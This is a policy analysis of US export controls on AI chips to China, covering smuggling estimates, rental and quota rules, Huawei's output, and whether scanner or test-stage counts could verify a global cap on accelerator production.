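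Nvidia repeatedly designed chips for China just below U.S. export limits. When the 2022 rule restricted the speed of connections between chips, Nvidia cut the speed on its chips for China from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The 2023 rule ended sales of those chips, and Nvidia offered the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its size. The U.S. government required a license for the H20 in April 2025 and approved sales in August in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 it eased its review of H200 sales to China, subject to limits on quantity.

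Before November 2026, sellers needed a license to ship advanced accelerators to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Enforcing this requirement outside the United States depends partly on local courts. In October 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Its economy minister said then that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list but gave no date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Singapore also had no law against such exports, so it charged suspected smugglers with fraud and money laundering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

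### How many accelerators are smuggled into China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed recent estimate, puts the total of AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The estimate excludes the dies TSMC made for Sophgo.

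On the export side, Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up roughly nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither allegation has been proven in court.

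Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to cover undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators find about a quarter of the volume, partly because that is close to detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for it in one place and 10 to 60 percent in another. If investigators had correctly identified 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, a detection rate of 10 percent would imply a total of 2 million, and a rate of 80 percent would imply 250,000.

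On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and estimated that dealers handle 82 percent of smuggled chips. Taking a middle value from each range gives

75 dealers × 1,560 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The full simulation for 2024 and 2025 gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI averaged the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the export side. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the final range.

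Other estimates are similar. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But the three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its dealer calculation on CNAS's.

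Trade statistics provide a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

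If the median estimate is right, smuggling gave China about half as much computing power as its legal imports and domestic production combined. The controls still raised prices and kept China from buying freely, but officials did not know where a large share of the chips ended up.

### Renting instead of buying

A company that cannot buy accelerators can rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as US controls on China tightened, partly because their data centers served Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer.

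BIS changed course with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on November 19. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is

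12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

The same threshold is about 300 Blackwell GPUs, or slightly more than four NVL72 racks. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts to users.

The rule still applies after the sale. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data center checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign.

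BIS also required licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the chips' buyer, destination, quantity and TPP each month. Those reports could help officials count chips as well as deny them to particular buyers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data center or to several linked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers, 7,000 in total, without crossing it. Scattered chips are less useful for training one large model, but they can run finished models for many users.

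The legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls and claims its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. If a court agreed that BIS needed new authority, BIS could still control chip sales to foreign data centers but might struggle to control what their owners rent out.

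### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments have coordinated for decades to deny nuclear exports to particular buyers. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The members agree on lists of reactor parts, enrichment equipment and other sensitive goods, and on conditions for selling them. These guidelines are not a treaty, so each member applies them through its own export laws.

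Members tell one another when they refuse to sell certain goods that also have civilian uses. Other members agree to consult the refusing government before they approve essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for a buyer to go from one supplier to the next until someone agrees. Under a similar arrangement for chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States could share their refusals.

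The guidelines don't limit what members produce for themselves. The United States, Russia and France can enrich as much uranium and build as many reactors as they like, and no member has to prove to the others how much it has made. Members only have to agree on sales to outsiders, which is much easier than agreeing on a cap.

Middlemen were also a problem in controlling nuclear technology. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with parts from small companies in several countries. One of these companies, a factory in Malaysia, made centrifuge components. In 2003 American and British intelligence traced a shipment of the components bound for Libya, and authorities intercepted it.

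Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections of all their nuclear material, so inspectors can check how a buyer uses a reactor after delivery. No comparable inspectors visit the data centers that buy accelerators, and BIS depends mostly on what sellers and operators report. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it is the main target of the chip controls and has a strong incentive to help its companies get around them.

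## Are country quotas and volume limits caps or partial denials?

Suppose that in the earlier example, where one maker sells 50 chips to A, 30 to B and 20 to C, the government lets C have 10 chips instead of none. If chips are scarce, A and B will buy the other 10, so C gets half of what it wanted and the world still gets 100.

A quota sets a numerical limit on what one buyer or country may receive, so it is a partial denial, and a complete denial is a quota of zero. Between January 2025 and March 2026 the US government wrote or drafted three rules of this kind, and none of them limited how many accelerators the world could make.

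### Country allowances in the AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. CustomsMobile's *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025), a copy of the regulation's list, names 18 favored partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Buyers there faced almost no limits. Buyers in countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal, as could the foreign subsidiaries of companies from those countries.

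Most of the world fell between these groups. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, each remaining country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900

Summaries such as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* put the limit at 50,000 GPUs, but a country that bought Blackwell GPUs would have used up its allowance with about 20,000. A government could double its country's allowance through an agreement with the United States.

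A country could also receive many chips outside its allowance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. These orders did not count against the allowance, so 30 companies that each bought the maximum could have brought in 51,000 H100s, as many as the allowance permitted.

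Large companies could apply to become "validated end users", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved in advance after checking their security. Their chips did not count against the country's total, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) says one approved local company could get over 300,000 H100s, more than six times its whole country's allowance. The law firm compared the system to wartime rationing and expected importers without this status to race each other for the rest of the national quota.

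BIS planned to keep the running total on a public dashboard by adding up licenses, starting from January 1, 2025. Exporters had to state the TPP of each license application separately for each country. Because the total counted licenses, it would have included chips that the exporter never shipped. It would have omitted chips that a country had installed before 2025, and it would not have shown whether chips stayed in the country they were sent to.

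Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but days earlier the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the bureau's statement that the rule "has never been enforced", so there is no record of how well country quotas would have worked.

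### One chip for China for every two sold at home

The Trump administration's own quota applies to sales to China. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for the H200 and comparable chips, and began to consider applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) summarizes the volume condition as half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use. The text of Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) confirms this and is more specific:

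TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The formula counts US and Chinese sales of a single product, from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application. If Nvidia has sold 1 million H200s for use in the United States, it can sell up to 500,000 to China. If it then sells another 400,000 at home, the limit rises to 700,000. China can receive at most a third of what the two countries buy together, but that combined total has no limit. Sales to other countries don't count.

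The limit applies to each product separately, so AMD's comparable MI325X has its own allowance, and American sales of Blackwell GPUs don't raise the H200 limit. The H200 limit should therefore stop rising as American customers move to newer chips, although the H200s they bought in earlier years will still count.

Exporters must also certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. As long as TSMC is short of capacity, this condition could be stricter than the 50 percent limit. Like the limit, it protects American supply. BIS says in the rule that it wants to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

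The exporter supplies the count of US shipments, and BIS says it will routinely check such figures by any method it considers appropriate. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' speed, memory and connections, but it does not have to check how many chips American customers received.

Officials may also have set limits on individual buyers. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed reports that the government was considering a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, with AMD's chips counting toward the same limit. In August, Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reported that licenses allowed up to 100,000 chips per company and that about ten companies had approval by mid-May. If ten companies each bought 100,000 H200s, China's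 total would be 1 million, and the 50 percent condition would require at least 2 million sales in the United States.

### What has reached China since January

China has received far fewer H200s than the US limits seem to allow. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s later in the summer, after China's economic planning agency approved the purchases one by one.

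Beijing was limiting imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, cites an earlier report that China's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. So a buyer's government can also set a quota, and the lower of the two limits determines how many chips arrive.

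The same Reuters report, citing two unnamed people, says about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020. If exporters shipped all those chips under the January rule, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with that stockpile. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company's licensed sales of all Hopper-generation products to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. That is $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, whereas an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the unnamed sources gave too high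 a figure. In the first case, a limit on sales and a limit on shipments could have very different results.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. The US condition remains in force, but for now Nvidia isn't using the allowance.

Chinese companies also ordered a product that the condition does not cover. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are slow enough to comply with US export rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. A quota on one model can therefore lead buyers to switch to another, and the maker may earn more from the substitute than it lost to the quota.

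### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026, news organizations described a draft US rule for chip exports to the rest of the world. Under the reported terms, installations of up to 1,000 chips would have received a simplified review, and larger ones, up to 100,000, would have needed assurances from the buyer's government. For installations of 200,000 chips or more, the United States could also have asked that government for security commitments or investment in American AI infrastructure.

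Unlike the Diffusion rule's allowances, these steps would have let a country that accepted the conditions keep buying. American officials could have offered more chips in return for investment or better security. The steps would not have set a maximum for any country, and the total for all countries would have depended on how many governments agreed to the terms.

BIS never put the draft into force. National Law Review treats the November 2026 rule as the replacement for the Diffusion rule, after a year and a half without one. The new rule's threshold applies to rented computing power, not to how many chips a country may buy.

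### What officials have to count

To enforce a quota, officials must know who the buyer is, as they would for a complete denial, and how much that buyer has already received from every seller. If a limit of 75,000 chips per customer covers both Nvidia and AMD, neither company can calculate a customer's total alone, because each knows only its own sales. BIS could add up the sales because both companies must apply to it for licenses.

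Counting exports to a country is still much easier than counting the world's production. Exporters have invoices and shipping records, and the US government has authority over them. It doesn't need Taiwan to admit inspectors to a fab or test plant, and officials don't have to estimate yields or look for secret factories. Under an allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents, a 5 percent error in a country's total might let through 2,500 too many, which would hardly matter to the policy.

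Resale does much more damage. Suppose Nvidia's records show 1 million H200s sold for use in the United States and 500,000 sold to China, exactly at the limit. If smugglers moved 100,000 of the American chips to China, the true figures would be 900,000 and 600,000:

600,000 ÷ 900,000 ≈ 67 percent

The limit should have been 450,000, so China would have 150,000 more chips than the rule was meant to allow. The smuggled chips would add to China's stock, and because Nvidia's records still counted them as American sales, they would also permit more exports to China. This could happen even if Nvidia reported its sales honestly.

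Country allowances are also open to resale across borders. If a country had used up its allowance of 50,000 chips, a company there could have bought 80,000 more through firms in four neighboring countries that each had 20,000 left. The Diffusion rule required licenses for re-exports too, but BIS would have had to notice the re-exports to enforce this. The exception for small orders would have made them harder to notice, since a middleman could have set up several companies and bought 1,700 H100s through each. PC Gamer raises a similar doubt about the limit per Chinese customer, because Chinese authorities could help hide the real buyers.

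### When do quotas add up to a cap?

The table returns to the maker with three buyers and treats A as the domestic one.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| C may have 10 | 55 | 35 | 10 | 100 |
| C may have half as many as A; the maker expands | 80 | 30 | 40 | 150 |
| B may have 25 and C 15; A has no quota | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| A may have 40, B 25 and C 15 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 80 |
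| The same quotas, but a second maker outside the rule sells 20 to C | 40 | 25 | 35 | 100 |

The total is guaranteed to stay at 80 only if every buyer, including the domestic one, has a quota and the rule covers every producer. If A has no quota, it can buy whatever the others are not allowed to. If the rule leaves out one producer, that producer's output comes on top of the quotas.

For countries, the Montreal Protocol's definition of consumption as production plus imports minus exports shows why this works. Every export from one country is an import into another, so when all countries are added together, trade cancels out:

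sum of all countries' consumption = world production

Limits on each country's consumption therefore limit world production if they cover all countries and count accelerators in makers' warehouses as consumption. If they leave out this stock, makers could keep producing above the total of the quotas and sell the surplus when the agreement ends.

To reduce total production, the quotas must also add up to less than companies would otherwise produce. If a hundred countries had each used the Diffusion rule's default allowance in full, they would have received a total of 5 million H100-equivalents, a large amount for countries that had bought few accelerators before. Some of those allowances would probably have gone unused, and the unused part would not have reduced production anywhere.

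The Diffusion rule was far from meeting these conditions. It set almost no limit on the United States and its 18 partners, which were already receiving most of the world's accelerators, and Huawei could make as many chips for Chinese buyers as SMIC could supply. Export law does not cover domestic sales, so Congress would have had to authorize a quota for American buyers. Even a complete set of quotas would have to meet the condition for a verified cap.

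## Why can a point that works for export denial fail for a verified cap?

Leading accelerators made outside China depend on EUV scanners, which are well suited to export denial because ASML sells a few dozen a year and the Dutch government must license each export. But a cap limits how many accelerators fabs produce, and counting scanners alone doesn't establish that number, because the same scanner can print accelerators, phone processors or memory chips.

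### From scanners to gigawatts

In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated how many scanners AI chips require. He measures chips in gigawatts, where one gigawatt is enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill data centers that draw that much power. One gigawatt of data centers costs about $50 billion, and the chips need about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, 6,000 at 5 nanometers and 170,000 wafers of memory.

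A 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, of which about 20 use EUV. If an exposure is one pass of a whole wafer through a scanner, the 3-nanometer wafers need

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million exposures

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A scanner exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so in a year it manages

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures

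Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounds to three and a half.

He puts the number of EUV scanners already in the world's fabs at 250 to 300. He expects ASML to deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700 at the end of the decade. Those machines could support

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year

Patel notes that this assumes every scanner works on AI, which will not happen. If all 700 printed phone and PC chips instead, they would produce almost no AI chips. An inspector with an exact count of the scanners would know only that the world's EUV fabs made somewhere between zero and 200 gigawatts of AI chips.

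Counting scanners alone leaves too wide a range of possible output to verify a cap. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, the 250 to 300 existing machines could make 71 to 86 gigawatts a year, while Patel expects data centers in the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Suppose governments agreed on a worldwide limit of 40 gigawatts a year and the fabs made only 30. Inspectors who had counted only scanners could not rule out 86, so they could not verify the cap. To verify it by counting machines alone, the parties would have to cut the world's fleet to 140 scanners, which AI companies would have to share with phone and PC makers.

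### Why the upper bound keeps moving

ASML keeps making its scanners faster. Patel says their throughput and accuracy have more than doubled since the early models. ASML also plans to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, and fabs can upgrade some older machines. For simplicity, Patel leaves these improvements out of his estimate that 700 scanners could support 200 gigawatts. If average throughput rose by a third, the same scanners could support about 267 gigawatts.

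Scanners also last a long time. Fabs began using EUV in volume around 2020, and Patel expects that in 2030 they will still be using machines from that period. If every government stopped ASML's sales tomorrow, the installed scanners could still make as much as 86 gigawatts of AI chips a year. ASML could also stop supplying spare parts and service, but that would eventually stop production of phone chips too.

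Exposures per chip depend on the chip's design and the manufacturing process. Chiam and colleagues note that N3E, a later version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process, uses far fewer EUV layers than the first version, N3B. If a new process needed 15 EUV exposures per wafer instead of 20, Patel's gigawatt would need about three scanners, and 700 scanners could support about 230 gigawatts. Design also matters because, by Chiam and colleagues' estimate, the phone wafers that could make 700,000 Rubin GPUs could instead make about 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs.

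Some accelerators need no EUV exposures. According to Patel, all of China's 7-nanometer capacity uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which print the finest layers in several passes. An EUV count therefore misses all of Huawei's domestic output.

Fabs outside China could go back to DUV too. When an interviewer asked whether they could add 50 or 100 gigawatts by making AI chips on old 7-nanometer lines, Patel thought it possible if computing power became valuable enough, but unlikely on a large scale. Large models run on hundreds of chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one, so operators using 7-nanometer chips lose more performance than a comparison of chip speeds would suggest. A limit on EUV output would give them more reason to accept that loss.

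### Could scanner records close the gap?

Fabs record which mask a scanner used on each batch of wafers so that engineers can trace defects. Inspectors with access to these records could learn much more than by counting machines.

The simplest use would be to look for undeclared wafers. Suppose a fab's ten scanners record 5.9 million exposures in a year, but the wafers it declares account for only 5.6 million. The other 300,000 exposures would be enough for 15,000 3-nanometer wafers, or about a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers in Patel's gigawatt. Test wafers and redone faulty layers would explain some of the difference, so inspectors would need to know how many of these extra exposures are normal for that fab.

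Inspectors could not tell from total exposures whether a declared wafer carried phone processors or accelerators. They would have to know what each mask prints, which they might be able to infer from die size without seeing the circuits. A scanner exposes at most 26 by 33 millimeters of a wafer at a time, or 858 square millimeters. A Blackwell die nearly fills that area, whereas Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor measures 137 square millimeters, so about six would fit by area. A designer could defeat this check by building an accelerator from small dies, and Huawei has already begun using smaller ones. According to Epoch AI, each die in its 950 series measures about 400 square millimeters, down from 665 in the previous generation, probably to improve yields.

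Product-level records would solve that problem by linking each batch of wafers to a customer, a design and the resulting packages. To rely on these records, inspectors would need the fab's production database, a copy of the scanner log that the fab could not edit, and permission to compare wafers with the records. The inspectors would learn how many wafers each customer ordered and could probably work out the fab's closely guarded yields. Even then, they would only be estimating a number that inspectors at final test could count directly. Scanner logs would be more useful for finding undeclared production at a known fab than for establishing the total.

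### Whose consent each function needs

The Dutch government can keep scanners out of China without Beijing's consent. A worldwide verified cap would require inspectors at TSMC's plants in Taiwan and the memory makers' plants in South Korea, and in China at SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT. China would have to admit inspectors from governments that were trying to slow its chip industry. An inspector's report on which machines SMIC uses, or where its yields are poor, would help the United States decide what to restrict next.

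Accurate declarations could also expose Huawei's suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 510,000 accelerators in 2026 with foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in later. Sophgo lost its TSMC supply after one TSMC die was found in a Huawei accelerator, and inspectors inside Huawei's packaging plants could make similar discoveries every week.

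China would probably demand the same access in return, as the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Chinese inspectors would then examine production records for Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and, later, Arizona. American officials who want to deny those chips to China would have to let Chinese officials study how TSMC makes them.

Some supporters of export controls think denial can make a mutual cap less necessary. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes an argument, associated with Anthropic and others, that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if controls also slow China. With a large enough lead, the United States would not need to know exactly how many chips China makes. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would raise the ratio of American to Chinese available computing power from 6 to 12 in 2027.

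That approach does not limit total output, and it gives China no assurance about what the United States is doing. It also depends on Chinese production staying low. Under the same strict controls, Rhodium's estimate for 2030 is 17 times if China expands its chip output slowly and 5 times if it expands quickly. American officials would eventually need a good estimate of Chinese production to decide how much they could safely slow down.

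### How denial moves production out of sight

Before September 2020, inspectors could have counted Huawei's advanced dies at TSMC. After US rules ended that business, Huawei relied partly on dies that TSMC made for Sophgo and on stockpiled HBM. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese firms together held about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024. A count at TSMC's own packaging and test plants would have missed the accelerators that Huawei's partners assembled from these dies and memory.

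Huawei is moving more of the work into its own plants. The Decoder, citing research by SemiAnalysis, reports that a new company in Huawei's supply chain, SiCarrier, makes chipmaking tools. It also reports a forecast that Huawei's own factories could match or exceed SMIC's capacity in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs whose ownership is unclear. US export controls often name particular companies, so a Chinese firm may have reason to hide who owns a plant.

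Denial has also made it harder to see where finished Nvidia chips go. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign chips supply nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth. It also describes an analysis that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading Chinese AI models, though Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle those chips. The United States restricted rentals in November 2026, and a consultant quoted by Hindustan Times expects middlemen to look for capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

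Smuggling and rental would undermine an agreement that gave each country its own limit, but not a cap on production. TSMC made the smuggled and rented chips, so inspectors there could have counted them. Accelerators from Chinese plants are harder to account for, since no outsider counts them at any stage.

### How many accelerators does China make?

Most estimates concern Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, and they differ by up to a factor of five for 2025. The US Commerce Department told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) describes a report in which Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million. Both had an interest in the answer, since the Commerce Department runs the export controls and Nvidia was asking for permission to sell H200s to China.

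*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, has a main case that follows the high end of the public estimates he reviewed and a high case that is twice the main case.

| Estimate | Accelerators in 2025 | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all Chinese makers | 200,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | |
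| McGuire, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| SemiAnalysis, reported by The Decoder | 805,000 | |
| Nvidia | 1 million | |

SemiAnalysis has estimates at both ends of the range. McGuire cites its estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of HBM. Part of the gap may come from comparing dies with chips, since 1.5 million dies make only 750,000 of the two-die 910C.

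Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is the most detailed, because it works out what memory Huawei could get for each model:

- **750,000 of the 950PR**, which probably uses ordinary low-power memory instead of HBM.
- **430,000 of the 910C**, with HBM from the 2024 stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
- **240,000 of the 950DT**, with HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC.
- **80,000 of the 950DT**, with HBM smuggled in 2026.

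Domestic HBM therefore supports only 16 percent of the total. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling figures are weak. It assumed that unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors came from smuggled HBM, then divided that revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, that Huawei would ship about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, twice as many as the year before. The match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 figure, which comes from a news report about Huawei's own plans, and the Journal's sources were people who knew those plans.

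Estimates of factory capacity vary even more. SemiAnalysis gives what it calls a conservative figure for SMIC of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or below by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI* reports a much lower estimate from Morgan Stanley for all of China, 8,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 20,000 in 2027, even though that estimate includes processes up to 12 nanometers. For 2030, Morgan Stanley forecasts 50,000, while World Journal reports that Chinese chipmakers plan more than 500,000.

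Other parties to a cap would have to use the highest plausible figure for any plant they could not inspect. In 2026 that would still be manageable. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators into 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output is no more than 6 percent of Nvidia's, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Other Chinese makers would add to that total. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026.

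The unknown quantity could be much larger by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, 12 to 18 million in 2030. Parties that had to allow for 18 million uncounted H100-equivalents would have to cut their own production by the same amount to be sure that the total stayed under the cap.

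Better intelligence might narrow the range of estimates for American officials. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses computing power without a system for identifying customers, and expresses hope that the government secretly maintains a credible estimate. Such an estimate could guide export controls, but it could not verify a cap to China's satisfaction, because China would have no reason to trust a figure the United States kept secret.

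### How much of this production did denial cause?

Nvidia told the US government that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China. Recent spending plans give that argument some support. Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia products in 2027. After the November rule, Tencent was considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were also shifting money toward their own chips, though none of the three had settled on an amount.

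But China was building a domestic chip industry before these controls existed. It set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn 2026) describes a third, $47.5 billion fund launched in May 2024, and rules in Shanghai and other cities that require state-owned data centers to buy more than half their chips from Chinese makers. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep supporting domestic chips with such rules whatever the United States does.

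Relaxing export denial for the H200 did not weaken China's policy of self-sufficiency. Beijing kept most of the chips out even after the United States began to allow sales, and World Journal reports that a vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, had warned large AI companies that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. But Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners had learned from repeated changes in US rules not to depend on American supply, so this is only a partial test and cannot show what Beijing would have done if the controls had never existed.

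Denial has also made chips harder to produce in China. Chinese fabs have no EUV scanners, and Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output is usable. When factories already sell everything they can make, extra orders raise prices and waiting times more than they raise production. Freedom Bunker notes that Chinese suppliers can't replace all the lost Nvidia capacity and that Tencent's total spending may fall in 2027.

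On this evidence, denial has probably reduced the number of accelerators China makes so far. Its clearest effect has been on where Chinese designers get them made. It could eventually raise output if companies such as SiCarrier develop tools they would not have attempted while ASML's were available.

### The reverse case: packaging and final test

Accelerators are much easier to count at packaging and final test than at the scanner, but denial works badly there. A plant that refuses a customer stops only the chips it would have handled, and the customer can hire another packager or build its own line.

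Chinese firms packaged the dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo, so a refusal by TSMC's packaging plants would not have stopped Huawei. Epoch AI calls packaging a strength for China, because foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades.

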